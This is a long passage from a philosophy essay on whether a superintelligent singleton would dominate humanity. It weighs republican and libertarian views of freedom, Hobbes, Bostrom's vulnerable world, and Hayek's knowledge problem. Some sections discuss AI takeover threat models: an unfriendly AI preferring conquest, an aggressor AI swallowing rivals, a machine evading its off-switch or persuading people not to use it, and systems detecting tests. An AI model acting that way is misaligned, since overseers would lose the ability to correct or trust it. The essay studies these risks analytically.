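Republicans would answer that a law of nature has no will and so can't be anyone's master. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, reports that the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram use this point to argue for automated government, since algorithms have no wills and can apply a rule without an official's moods or prejudices. Sparks and Jayaram add that citizens must have equal influence over the people in charge of the algorithms, because the algorithms might otherwise just pass on their makers' will.

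Hamilton finds this kind of domination in today's advertising and social media systems. For example, someone secretly shopping for an engagement ring may use a private browser window so that advertisements don't give the surprise away. The shopper has adapted to a company's power before anyone has interfered. But an AI that governed the world, which Yudkowsky himself called a mind, would have to make decisions in situations nobody had foreseen rather than apply a fixed rule.

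If his comparison meant that the machine could never come to want to interfere, he was describing something like the "could not" that Sparrow asks for, and the two disagree mainly about whether anyone can build such a machine. If he meant only that interference would be extremely unlikely, Sparrow's objection still applies, because it doesn't depend on how likely interference is.

The evidence for the two kinds of solidity is also very different. Physicists have tested gravity for centuries, but nobody has tested the motives of a superintelligence, and the results would be hard to trust if it could tell it was being tested, as today's most advanced AI systems often can. Gravity also works without interpretation, whereas a machine that prevented people from hurting anyone without consent would have to decide what counted as hurting and consent, and people would have to live with its decisions.

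Yudkowsky offered the Sysop as a prediction about what a friendly superintelligence might find necessary, and said the decision would be up to the superintelligence. He also thought the idea would be dangerous nonsense if the mind were human.

### Counting the chance of interference

Some defenders of negative liberty think they can explain what is wrong with a powerful ruler without Pettit's theory. Ian Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), and Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), hold that a person is unfree to do something only if somebody else makes it impossible. As Pettit notes, this view is narrower than Berlin's, since it counts only removing an option as interference. On their account, a person's overall freedom depends on how many combinations of actions are open to them and how likely others are to prevent each one. A ruler's unused power therefore reduces freedom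 in proportion to the chance that the ruler will use it.

Suppose a person has ten options, and a ruler could block any of them at will but has only a 0.1% chance of blocking any given one. On Carter and Kramer's view, the person has 10 × 0.999 = 9.99 options, almost as many as with no ruler. On Pettit's view, the person has no free options, because the ruler's uncontrolled power covers all ten. The table compares this ruler with three other cases. Both scores are simplifications, since Pettit cares mainly about the basic liberties, and Carter and Kramer count combinations of actions.

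| Who could interfere | Chance of blocking an option | Carter and Kramer | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ruler able to block all ten options, who hardly ever wants to | 0.1% | 9.99 | 0 |
| The same ruler in a much worse mood | 50% | 5 | 0 |
| A ruler whom the courts keep away from six of the options | 50% for the other four | 8 | 6 |
| A neighbour who wants to interfere 10% of the time, and whom the police stop 99 times in 100 | 0.1% | 9.99 | About 10 |

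The kind ruler and the hostile neighbour are equally likely to interfere, but Pettit's view treats them as opposites. Carter and Kramer judge both cases by the overall chance of interference. Pettit asks how likely interference would be if the other party wanted to interfere, and the answer is 100% for the ruler but 1% for the neighbour. Lovett and Pettit explain that republicans do take probability into account, although critics often suppose otherwise. Republicans want protections that are as likely as possible to work against anyone who turns hostile, however unlikely that person is to do so.

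Carter and Kramer can also explain what is wrong with having to flatter a ruler. A person can do each of the ten actions with or without flattery, which makes 20 combinations. If the ruler blocks flatterers 0.1% of the time and everyone else always, the person has 10 × 0.999 + 10 × 0 = 9.99 combinations left out of 20. The person has lost about half of their freedom, though the ruler almost never interferes with flatterers. Counting combinations is a good answer to the puzzle of the slave who seems to grow freer as he learns to please his master. He has gained some options, but he can take them only while pleasing his master.

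Flattery reduces a person's options only if the ruler responds to its absence. If the ruler doesn't care about flattery, all 20 combinations remain open with a 99.9% chance each, for a total of 19.98. Yudkowsky's machine presumably wouldn't care about compliments. Sparrow's prediction that people would try to please it assumes that pleasing it would work, or at least that they would think so, since frightened people might flatter a machine even if it took no notice.

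Even a small chance of oppression can matter a great deal under a permanent ruler. If the machine had an independent 0.1% chance each year of starting to oppress people, the chance that it would do so at least once in a thousand years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if the 0.1% instead expressed doubt about whether the designers had got the machine's motives right in the first place, the risk wouldn't build up over time, because they would already have succeeded or failed.

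### Whether other people are already our masters

If unused power is enough to make people unfree, they may already be unfree without a superintelligence. Simpson argues that they always are. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with the slave together, though none could alone. If one master is hostile and the other two are kind, the slave depends on both kind masters, since either could join the hostile one. If all three are kind, two would have to turn against him, but he still has reason to stay on good terms with them.

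Everyone is in a position like this slave's, because everyone lives among people who could gang up on them. The state can protect a person from such groups, but then the people must be strong enough to resist the state. Any group strong enough to do that could also overpower any single person. Simpson concludes that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense, including kings and generals. If he is right, a superintelligence couldn't take republican freedom away, because nobody has ever had it.

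Lovett and Pettit reply with the example of a woman who jogs through a park. Any two of her neighbours could attack her successfully if they worked together, but each would first have to know that the other was willing, and they would need a plan for where and when to meet. In a decent society, even raising the subject is risky. Until they have found each other and made a plan, they can't attack her and so don't dominate her. In a café in the segregated American South, by contrast, each white customer already knew that the others would help to throw out a black customer, so they dominated him before anyone acted.

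This defence of republican freedom is convincing, and it makes a superintelligent singleton look worse. The neighbours are harmless because they would have to find allies, but a singleton needs none. Pettit also relies on the people's ability to resist their government to keep it from becoming a master, and a singleton would leave them too weak to do so. The defence is less reassuring about a group of powerful AIs, which might find it very easy to learn one another's intentions and agree on a plan.

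Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, suggests a different answer, based on the work of Dorothea Gädeke. On this account, somebody's ability to interfere with you is domination only if it rests on a lasting, structural inequality of power, so a passing stranger doesn't dominate you. The gap between people and a superintelligence would probably last as long as any inequality could.

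Simpson concludes that freedom depends partly on civic virtue, meaning the good character of one's fellow citizens. Defenders of a friendly AI might ask why freedom couldn't equally depend on the good character of a machine. But a single failure in a singleton could end people's freedom, whereas a gang could do so only if several people turned bad at once.

### Masters and inferiors

Kolodny thinks republicans are wrong about what makes a master objectionable. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that people have a claim not to stand beneath anyone else in a social hierarchy. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) calls the republican worry about domination an "unstable amalgam" of two other worries, about protection from invasion and about hierarchy. He thinks that once these are separated, there is little left for the idea of domination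 to explain.

He also holds that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another. He had collective bodies in mind, not machines, but the same reasoning seems to imply that a superintelligence couldn't be anyone's superior. Everyone would live under the same power, and this wouldn't place any person above another. If a few people commanded an obedient superintelligence, they would stand above everyone else on Earth. On this view, living under them would be far worse than living under the machine, even if daily life were exactly the same.

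Sparrow's comparison of humans to pets raises a doubt about that conclusion. Most people would say that a dog ranks below its owner, so rank doesn't seem to require two human beings. Kolodny traces the human dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of social animals, and people might well feel the same dislike of being inferior to a talking machine that granted or refused them permission.

Pettit objects that inferiority in Kolodny's sense depends too much on attitudes, because it requires the stronger party to exercise or welcome its power, or the weaker party to submit to it. If a singleton neither exercises nor welcomes its power, and its subjects don't submit to it because they haven't noticed it, they aren't its inferiors for Kolodny, but Pettit would say that it still dominates them.

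### When reform has no target

The usual republican remedy for a dominating institution is to reform it. Citizens can narrow its mandate, oversee it more closely or replace its officials. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this remedy "loses its target" when the domination comes from a gap in ability rather than from the institution's design.

The paper considers a superintelligence with a modest constitutional role, such as checking that states keep their treaties. Human institutions may suspend or dissolve it, its mandate expires unless they renew it, and it at least tries to do its job. Tony Rost tests this arrangement against six requirements:

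- legitimacy
- accountability
- openness to correction
- non-domination
- limits on its scope
- resilience when something fails

He finds structural failures in four of them: legitimacy, non-domination, scope and resilience. He thinks that better institutions might solve the problems of scope and resilience, but that legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory.

Central banks have a great deal of independent power, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor, and sometimes alter the bank's mandate. A secretive bank may still have to answer questions, so one check can work when another fails. All these checks depend on the overseers' ability to judge the bank's work, which requires what Rost calls cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. Existing theories take this similarity for granted because every ruler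 so far has been human, but it would not hold under a superintelligence.

The checks on a superintelligence would weaken together. A right to switch the machine off would offer little protection if the machine could evade the switch or persuade everyone not to use it. Judging it by its results might not help either, because it could influence the measures people used. Its scope would also tend to grow without any seizure of power. For example, legislatures impressed by its work on treaties might assign it more and more tasks, each by a democratic vote.

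Rost considers the objection that his test is rigged because it applies requirements from democratic theory to a ruler that people by definition can't understand. He replies that the test doesn't condemn everything, since it gives mixed results for sentencing software, central banks and emergency powers. This shows that the test is useful, but any test that requires people to understand their ruler will still fail one they can't understand. Whether a superintelligence would be so far beyond human understanding is an open question, since checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

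The paper deals only with a single machine, and Rost accepts that several machines with different goals might check one another. He also suggests that future theorists might replace contestation with structural limits that would hold however capable the machine was. Those limits would again have to make the ruler unable to interfere, because people could no longer stop a ruler that had only chosen not to interfere if it changed its mind.

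### Accepting domination

Luck thinks a person could agree that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and still want it to exist. He compares it to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. Anyone persuaded by Sparrow should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Luck expects believers, and others who would like there to be a God, to reject one of Sparrow's premises instead. Anarchists might not mind the conclusion, since Bakunin wrote that if God really existed, it would be necessary to abolish him.

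Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which luxury has corrupted humanity, and people plan to destroy or enslave every other civilisation in the galaxy. A machine unable to act against human interests lets them do it, while a machine with that ability stops them. He argues that the second future is plainly better, so people should want as much freedom as is compatible with having a ruler that would step in for the right reasons. He draws a limited comparison with parents, who need some unchecked power over their children to bring them up.

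Luck needs the galactic example to show that a ruler may override people for their own good, but it only justifies stopping people from attacking others, which almost every libertarian already accepts. Parents' power over their children also ends when the children grow up. Luck acknowledges that adults differ from children in important ways, and isn't especially confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

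### What a defender of negative liberty can reject

A libertarian who believes only in negative liberty can accept that people should want to be free and that a superintelligence could interfere with them at will. They would reject the premise that freedom requires that nobody dominates you. If freedom is only the absence of interference, people are free as long as the machine leaves them alone, and Sparrow's conclusion doesn't follow.

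Sparrow suspects that negative liberty is popular among writers on friendly AI because it suits the technology billionaires who have funded some of their organisations. That might help explain why they favour it, but it isn't an argument against it.

A libertarian who gives this reply must accept that a kind slave-owner's slave is free, or very nearly so. Most libertarians can still condemn slavery, because they believe in self-ownership as well as negative liberty. On that view, the slave-owner wrongs the slave by claiming to own him, even if he never gives an order. They could object to a superintelligence on the same ground if it claimed a right over people's bodies or labour. If it claimed only the right to stop people from attacking one another, they would need a different objection.

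Rejecting Pettit's theory also doesn't remove the danger. Someone who measures freedom by the chance of interference still needs to know that chance and have some way to reduce it if it is high. Rost's findings about accountability and correction don't depend on any theory of domination. If people can neither understand nor correct a superintelligence, they can't tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 50%, or reduce it.

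## The argument that freedom needs a single final authority

A defender of a singleton can concede that its subjects could not measure or reduce the danger it posed, but question how much safer they would be without it. People with no single authority over them are in danger from one another, and they may be unable to measure or reduce that danger either.

Thomas Hobbes made the classic case in *Leviathan* (1651), most of which he wrote in exile during the English civil wars. He imagined people living without a government. They needn't be wicked to end up fighting, because each has some reason to fear the others, striking first is the safest defence, and everybody knows that everybody else can work this out. Even the strongest person isn't safe, because the weakest can kill him by trickery or with the help of friends. These people are free to do whatever they like, but they don't plant crops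 that someone else will take, and they have little reason to trust promises that nobody enforces. Hobbes concluded that they should all submit to one sovereign whose judgement was final. He knew that people could imagine many evils coming from so much power, but he thought the lack of it was worse.

Hobbes didn't think the whole world needed a sovereign. Kings were always pointing weapons at one another, but their subjects could still farm and trade, so he thought disorder among states was bearable. Anyone who applies his argument to the planet has to show that this disorder will become unbearable. Advanced weapons might make it so. If a small group in one country could release a virus that killed people everywhere, borders would protect nobody, and states would be as exposed to one another as individuals without a government in Hobbes's account.

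Someone who releases an engineered virus takes away every option from the people it kills, so libertarians can't dismiss this argument as a trade of freedom for safety. Republicans have a similar problem. Lovett and Pettit argued that neighbours don't dominate you if they would first have to find allies and make a plan, but a neighbour with a virus would need no allies.

### Four problems for rival powers

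Bostrom lists four problems that a singleton could solve and that many independent powers perhaps could not.

The first is the arms race. Suppose each of two states would most like to be armed while the other is not, would next prefer that neither is armed, and would least like to be the only one unarmed. Each does better by arming, whatever the other does. So both arm, though both would prefer that neither did. This is expensive even if no war follows. An authority above them could order both to disarm and could punish cheating.

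The second is a race for resources in space. Colonists who burn most of what they find to travel faster would reach the next star before colonists who stopped to build something. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson which predicts that, without a singleton, such a race would use up much of what everyone might have shared.

The third is extreme inequality. One state or small group might gain a decisive lead and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the wealth. The fourth is harmful evolution. If minds can copy themselves, the ones that copy fastest may crowd out those that spend time on anything they enjoy. A singleton could change which kinds of mind do well.

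A libertarian might accept some of these arguments and reject others. Disarming aggressors is close to what a minimal state does. For space, most libertarians would prefer property rights to a ruler, though somebody would have to enforce a claim to a distant star. The third argument is odd because a singleton would prevent one group from ruling everyone by ruling everyone itself. Bostrom defends it on the grounds that people who set up a singleton in advance could share its benefits more equally than a group that simply grabbed power. The fourth remedy is the most intrusive, because it means deciding which minds may multiply. Someone could easily want a singleton only to disarm aggressors, but one strong enough to do that would probably be strong enough to control which minds multiply as well.

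### The aggressor

Yudkowsky gave two more arguments in 2001, while discussing Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. In the novel, most people are minds running on computers in "polises", communities a few metres across that hold enormous populations, and all the polises are at peace. Yudkowsky asked why they would be, since being free, rich and immortal might make most people peaceful, but one aggressor is enough to start a war. He added that weapons improved much faster than defences during the twentieth century.

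He imagined that each new superintelligence founds its own polis, so everyone can choose which rules to live under. Most of these AIs are good, and a few are bad but keep to themselves. But sooner or later one is an aggressor, and it swallows everyone in the solar system who isn't already behind impregnable defences. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears.

He gave no figures, but suppose that each new AI has a 1% chance of being an aggressor able to defeat all the rest, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one aggressor among n AIs is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 AIs and over 99% for 500. Even five AIs carry a 4.9% risk, about the same as a lone singleton with a 5% chance of being bad.

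This result depends on two assumptions. One is that each AI's chance of being an aggressor is independent of the others'. But developers who use similar data and methods may all make the same mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that their shared method is flawed, that each AI has a 10% chance of being an aggressor if it is, and that none is an aggressor otherwise. Each AI's overall risk is still 1%, but the chance of at least one aggressor among 100 falls from 63% to 10%.

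The other assumption is that one aggressor is enough to cause disaster. If the good AIs could contain a few bad ones, disaster would require several aggressors in the same group of 100. The table shows how much this assumption matters.

| Aggressors needed for disaster | Risk if the AIs are independent | Risk if they may share a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% |
| 3 | 8% | 10% |
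| 4 | 1.8% | 10% |

If disaster takes four independent aggressors, 100 AIs are safer than a singleton. But a critic of singletons can't simply add the two corrections, because a shared flaw lowers the risk when one aggressor is enough and raises it when four are needed. Such a flaw tends to produce many aggressors at once. The case for a divided world is strongest when its AIs differ from one another and can jointly stop an attacker. Whether they can do so depends largely on defensive technology and deterrence.

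If one aggressor is enough to take over a divided world, that world eventually becomes a singleton too, under a ruler that nobody would have chosen.

### The community of torturers

If defences instead always beat attacks, every polis is safe from every other. Yudkowsky thought this raised a worse moral problem, because the rulers of one polis could create trillions of conscious minds and torture them, and nobody outside could break in to stop it.

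This is awkward for people who want a world of self-governing communities. A libertarian who believes in self-ownership has to say that the victims own themselves and that force in their defence would be justified. But Yudkowsky assumes that nobody has enough force to protect them. His proposed Sysop would avoid the problem by running beneath every community and refusing to carry out such acts.

A bad singleton, however, would be the largest possible community of torturers, with nobody outside it. If one of 100 equally large and impregnable communities turns bad, its victims are 1% of the population. A singleton with a 5% chance of being just as bad puts everyone at a 5% risk, so the expected number of victims is five times as high. By this measure, the argument favours a singleton only if it is less likely to turn bad than an average community. Torturers who can create minds might make their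 community far larger than the others, but a bad singleton could use the whole solar system to do the same.

Someone might still prefer the singleton because it offers a 95% chance that nobody is tortured, whereas some torture is almost certain among very many communities. I don't think we can settle that choice by arithmetic.

 

Yudkowsky admitted that both arguments rest on predictions. If someone showed that neither problem would arise, or that a Sysop wouldn't help, he would no longer have a reason to expect a Sysop. He also treated "no one entity can be trusted with power" as a factual claim that, if true, would oblige a friendly AI to leave humanity with many independent civilisations.

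### A vulnerable world

These arguments concern superintelligences, but humans with the wrong invention might be dangerous enough to raise the same problem. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

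His main example is a nuclear bomb that is easy to make. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. A government could ban nuclear physics, but some students would guess why, and some of them would tell others. It could seize batteries and window panes, but broken glass would still be everywhere. Even in his optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, and the survivors live with informers, police raids and constant monitoring.

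The hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the worst crimes.
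- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that last group. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and threats of punishment wouldn't deter them.

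He therefore considers policing that stops such people before they act. In his illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the recordings and alerts an officer when someone does something suspicious with their hands. Bostrom estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Since one unmonitored country could be enough for disaster, a global authority would also have to be able to compel every state to take part. He writes that a state which refused because it valued personal freedom too highly would be a delinquent, comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates.

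Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown that the world should do this. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He leaves the case against surveillance mostly to others. He wants the power to cover only acts that nearly everyone condemns, and suggests a system that works only with the permission of several independent bodies. He also lists narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Many liberals could accept such measures, but they would protect people only from dangers somebody had foreseen.

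Timing makes the full proposal harder to reject. A surveillance system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread in days, so by the time there is proof of the danger, it could be too late to build one. But any later government could misuse a system built in advance and left idle, a situation Bostrom himself calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

The anarchist William Gillis accepts the premise about weapons but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Transhumanism Implies Anarchism* (2016), he argues that new technology favours attack, because a defender has to guard every way in and an attacker needs only one. He expects that a hobbyist with an RNA printer will one day be able to make a virus worse than any in nature. But to control such tools, he argues, a government would have to watch every device, every workshop and everyone who knew how the tools worked, which would take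 a more complete tyranny than Hitler's or Stalin's.

In his 2018 review of *Superintelligence*, Gillis objected that Bostrom's surveillance proposal mostly ignores the danger from the government itself. A state that can stop people from inventing dangerous things can also stop them from inventing anything that would help them resist it, while it keeps adopting technologies that increase its own power. He found Bostrom's privacy safeguards, such as automatic blurring of intimate body parts, absurdly weak. He also thought that a dictator at least wants something, whereas the bureaucracy of a surveillance state could go on controlling people even when nobody wanted anything from it.

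This is a serious objection to any proposal that relies on later correction. Leakers, dissidents and rebels need to act without the authorities knowing, and Bostrom's system works by making that impossible. Requiring several bodies to approve each use would help only while they remained independent.

Gillis's alternative is much less convincing. He wants a culture of openness in which inventors share their advances and everybody resists anyone who seems to be acquiring unchecked power. He points to two centuries of anarchist practice in settling disputes by consensus. This approach might work with ambitious people who need others' cooperation. It offers little protection from someone who wants to kill everyone and needs only a printer to do it, and Gillis's own account of attack and defence implies that one such person could succeed.

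### When the single authority goes bad

Bostrom also acknowledges that a bad singleton would face none of the outside pressures that states face today. A state that adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors, and other states may invade or intervene. Its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may reach it, and reformers can point to a better-run country as a model. A good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it as insurance, but a bad one could abolish them.

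History gives some support to this worry. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany, and the example of richer and freer countries helped to discredit communism in Eastern Europe. Neither could have happened under a world government, because no country would be outside it. Law professor Ilya Somin, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that world government would make voters' ignorance worse, so even a democratic one could become a dictatorship.

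In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considered the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He puts the chance at 5% in an Econlib post (2008) that quotes the chapter. He especially feared that exaggerated worries about doomsday would persuade countries to unite, and that unification would be the greater threat. He concluded from the history of totalitarianism that few problems were as intolerable as they seemed at the time, and that doing nothing was often better than the cure.

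Caplan described the figure as guesswork and said he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect. The 5% already allows for the possibility that no world government ever forms. If the chance of one forming were 25%, his estimate would imply that a world government has a 20% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. In the earlier calculation, it would then take about 22 independent AIs, rather than five, to match the risk from a singleton.

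The loss of outside correction matters most if a divided world can survive its own mistakes. A country that ruins itself can recover with help from its neighbours, but if one virus or one hostile AI could destroy everybody, no neighbours would be left to help. For the same reason, Caplan's advice to do nothing suits poverty, which countries can escape slowly, better than it suits a weapon that could destroy everybody the first time it was used.

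### Trusting a few people with everything

Some people who worry about AI go further than Bostrom or Yudkowsky did. They suggest that it might be safest for one person, or a small group, to command an obedient superintelligence. They think this would be less dangerous than giving such machines to everybody, though still not a good arrangement.

Part of their case rests on the hope that a ruler with nothing to fear would be kinder. Besides having things to fear, past rulers listened to flatterers and needed other people's labour and land. Russian nobles, for instance, tended to squeeze their serfs hardest when they themselves were close to bankruptcy. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence could ask it for honest advice, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Most people show some kindness when it requires little sacrifice. On this theory, secure power would improve an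 ordinary person over the years rather than corrupt them.

Proponents also argue against making superintelligence widely available. A rifle gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but a superintelligence could design new weapons or a better superintelligence. Preventing this would require close surveillance of everyone's computers and factories, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that distribution was supposed to avoid.

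The second part is stronger than the first. It requires people who want to distribute power to explain how they would stop one owner from racing ahead. The theory about rulers is untested, and it leaves out how the ruler would gain power. A struggle for absolute power favours people who want it badly and will do whatever it takes, so the winner may not be an ordinary person. A winner who enjoyed cruelty would have no reason to stop. Even a decent ruler could tell the machine to be more flattering, or make an early moral mistake and never revisit it.

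### Hanson and Yudkowsky on competition

In *The One Ruler Obsession*, Hanson suspects that people are too quick to think in terms of a single ruler. When he taught law and economics, he sometimes asked undergraduates to propose property rules for asteroids, orbits and sunlight in a busy future solar system. He reports that about a third worried that one person or organisation would take over everything, and a similar share proposed a single government agency to settle every question, though his lectures had mentioned neither idea. He sees the same pattern in Friedrich Engels, who in 1844 predicted that competition would concentrate wealth in very few hands and wanted to abolish private property. He also sees it in people who fear that one AI will take over and hope that a good AI will do so first.

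Hanson doesn't report how many students both expressed the fear and made the proposal, so the two may have come partly from different people. People can also consistently fear a bad ruler and want a good one. His observation is more useful as a warning that if people habitually propose a central power when a problem looks complicated, the idea's popularity is poor evidence that a problem needs one.

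Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this in 2008, in blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson warned against treating a new technology as a "total war", in which each side believes that the other will accept nothing less than complete victory. This belief can be self-fulfilling, because a group that expects no mercy has no reason to share or trade. Hanson argued that every large innovation makes some people much richer than others, but that most people compete peacefully and the winners rarely do the losers much harm. He thought that anyone who expected AI to be different needed a very good argument.

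Yudkowsky replied that whether the winner can take everything depends on the technology, whatever people believe about it. He distinguished three cases:

- Progress is smooth, and nobody can take over even if rivals share nothing.
- Progress is steeper, and one group can pull ahead unless rivals share what they learn.
- Progress includes sudden jumps, and whoever makes the next discovery can take over even if everyone has shared until then.

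Fear of a total war can bring one about only in the second case. Yudkowsky put AI in the third. He added that an AI with no concern for people would compare what it could gain by trading with what it could gain by taking everything. If trade were worth 10 to it and conquest 1,000, it would choose conquest.

These numbers explain why an unfriendly AI would want to take over, but they don't establish that it could. Conquest is worth 1,000 only if it succeeds. If the chance of success were 0.5% and failure were worth nothing, the expected value of conquest would be 5, and the same AI would prefer to trade. Hanson was therefore right to ask for evidence of sudden jumps.

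They also disagreed about what competition would do to the future. Yudkowsky found a world without a singleton abhorrent. He expected independent powers to spend vast resources guarding themselves while the fastest colonists stripped the universe bare, as in Hanson's own model. He pointed out that any future that successfully bans slavery must be able to stop people from running enslaved minds on their computers. If no AI could leap ahead, he hoped that uploaded humans would set up a common operating system under a constitution, with majority control over its highest powers.

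He did leave room for something less than a singleton, writing that a satisfactory future needed at least some stable global properties that would prevent the worst abuses. Hanson relied on existing "systems of peace and property" to keep competition harmless. Inside a country, courts and police maintain those systems, and a firm that loses to a competitor can still count on them. Superintelligent rivals would need equally reliable protection, and if no single power could provide it, they would have to protect one another.

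## What economics says about a single ruler: knowledge and incentives

Two older arguments from economics bear on a singleton. The first, which libertarians use against any central authority, however kind, is that no ruler can know enough to run a whole society well. The second is that a ruler who expects to stay in power gains by leaving people enough to live on and work with. If the second argument is right, even a selfish singleton might be less terrible than it sounds.

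### What a planner would have to know

The economist Ludwig von Mises argued that without private owners, factories and machines would have no real prices, so socialist planners couldn't tell how best to use them. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could run a socialist economy efficiently by setting its prices. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that the board could never collect the facts it needed.

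Hayek had in mind facts such as which ship is about to sail half empty, which machine is idle, and which worker has an unused skill. A few people know each fact, and it soon goes out of date. Statistics lose such facts because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. Much of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning people can use it without being able to put it into words. Hayek concluded that a planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

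That man also needs to know something about the rest of the world, and he learns it from prices. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less of it or switch to something else, though hardly any of them know about the mine. They would do the same if the price rose because someone had found a new use for tin.

Hayek conceded that a single mind with all the facts could conceivably find the same solution as the market. He also admitted that real markets never adjust perfectly. His case against planning therefore rests on the claim that the facts can't all reach one place, and advanced AI puts that claim in doubt.

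### Whether AI could do the planning

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask who should own the assets of a business such as a chain of cafés. If only the local manager knows what the neighbourhood likes, headquarters gains little by owning the ovens, because it can't use them well without her. If she owns them, she can earn a living even if she falls out with headquarters, so she has more reason to learn her customers' tastes. This leads to Hayek's conclusion that decisions are best left to people with local knowledge.

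AI could change this in two ways. It turns know-how into data that headquarters can copy, and it lets headquarters handle far more data at once. In the model, central ownership is certain to produce more if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Here N is the number of cafés and K is the number headquarters can track. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of extra effort by λ, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could produce alone. With 100 cafés and α at 0.5, a headquarters that can track only ten cafés needs λ to be above 15. If it can track all 100, a λ of just over 1.5 is enough.

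Some businesses have already centralised decisions. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that AI able to do all human cognitive work would centralise decisions significantly further, though perhaps not steadily. They expect exceptions where data are scarce, where signals take too long to travel, or where people want a human to decide.

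All this evidence is about firms, and even a large firm is very different from a planned world. Walmart can plan its own shops partly because other firms and millions of customers produce prices it can use. A singleton that owned everything would have no outside prices, as Mises pointed out, and would have to calculate its own. Perhaps a superintelligence could do so, but until then it would have a selfish reason to let people trade freely, because it would learn from the prices. That reason would weaken as it got better at calculating without them.

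The café manager has some bargaining power because headquarters can't run the café without what she knows. She loses that power once a machine has copied her knowledge, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that people may also lose their reasons to acquire skills. Copying everybody's knowledge would require watching everybody closely. A planner that overcame Hayek's objection would therefore be more efficient than the Soviet planners but also much harder to resist.

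### Gillis's superintelligent Stalin

In his review of Bostrom's book, Gillis argues that greater intelligence would not make central planning work. He writes that a "superintelligent Stalin" could not perfectly satisfy the desires of billions of complicated brains, just as it could not crack certain codes. It would have to rely on approximate models of people, which would fail in unusual cases. He also argues that these limits mean people could resist such a ruler.

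Gillis adds the condition that P does not equal NP, the conjecture that computers can quickly check solutions to some problems they cannot quickly solve. A related assumption, that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, was refuted in October 2026. OpenAI released a refutation of this assumption, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that its AI had found, with a computer-checked proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described it in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Neither result settles whether P equals NP, so Gillis's condition may still hold, but resting anyone's freedom on the belief that a calculation is too hard for a machine now looks riskier.

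Whether P equals NP matters less than Gillis suggests. If P does not equal NP, no method solves every hard problem exactly and quickly, but a planner could still find good approximate answers. It would only have to do as well as real markets, which are also approximate. If P did equal NP, the planner could calculate much faster but would still lack any fact that nobody had given it. Hayek's argument is about missing facts, so it doesn't depend on whether P equals NP.

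### Planning people's lives and policing them

Yudkowsky's Sysop was meant to stop people from harming one another, not to run the economy. On 3 August 2001, two members of the Extropians mailing list, an early forum for people who hoped to enhance humanity through technology, argued over whether the Sysop would face Hayek's knowledge problem anyway.

The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg wrote that enlightened despots cannot exist because they would need accurate information about everyone's preferences, which no human ruler can get. An all-knowing AI would have to process about as much information as the whole society it watched. Whenever any part of society became more complex, the AI would have to grow to keep ahead, and its own workings would need watching too. It would therefore have to limit everyone's growth, or society would use most of its resources to monitor itself.

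Brian Atkins, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied that a protector needn't plan anyone's life. He compared the Sysop to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. People could own dangerous technology as long as they didn't use it against others. The Sysop would need to be as intelligent as the most intelligent being in its territory, but not as large as all the beings there put together. It could examine a new thing once, store the result and recognise the thing next time. Atkins expected the cost to stay fairly stable, like the cost of electricity or government.

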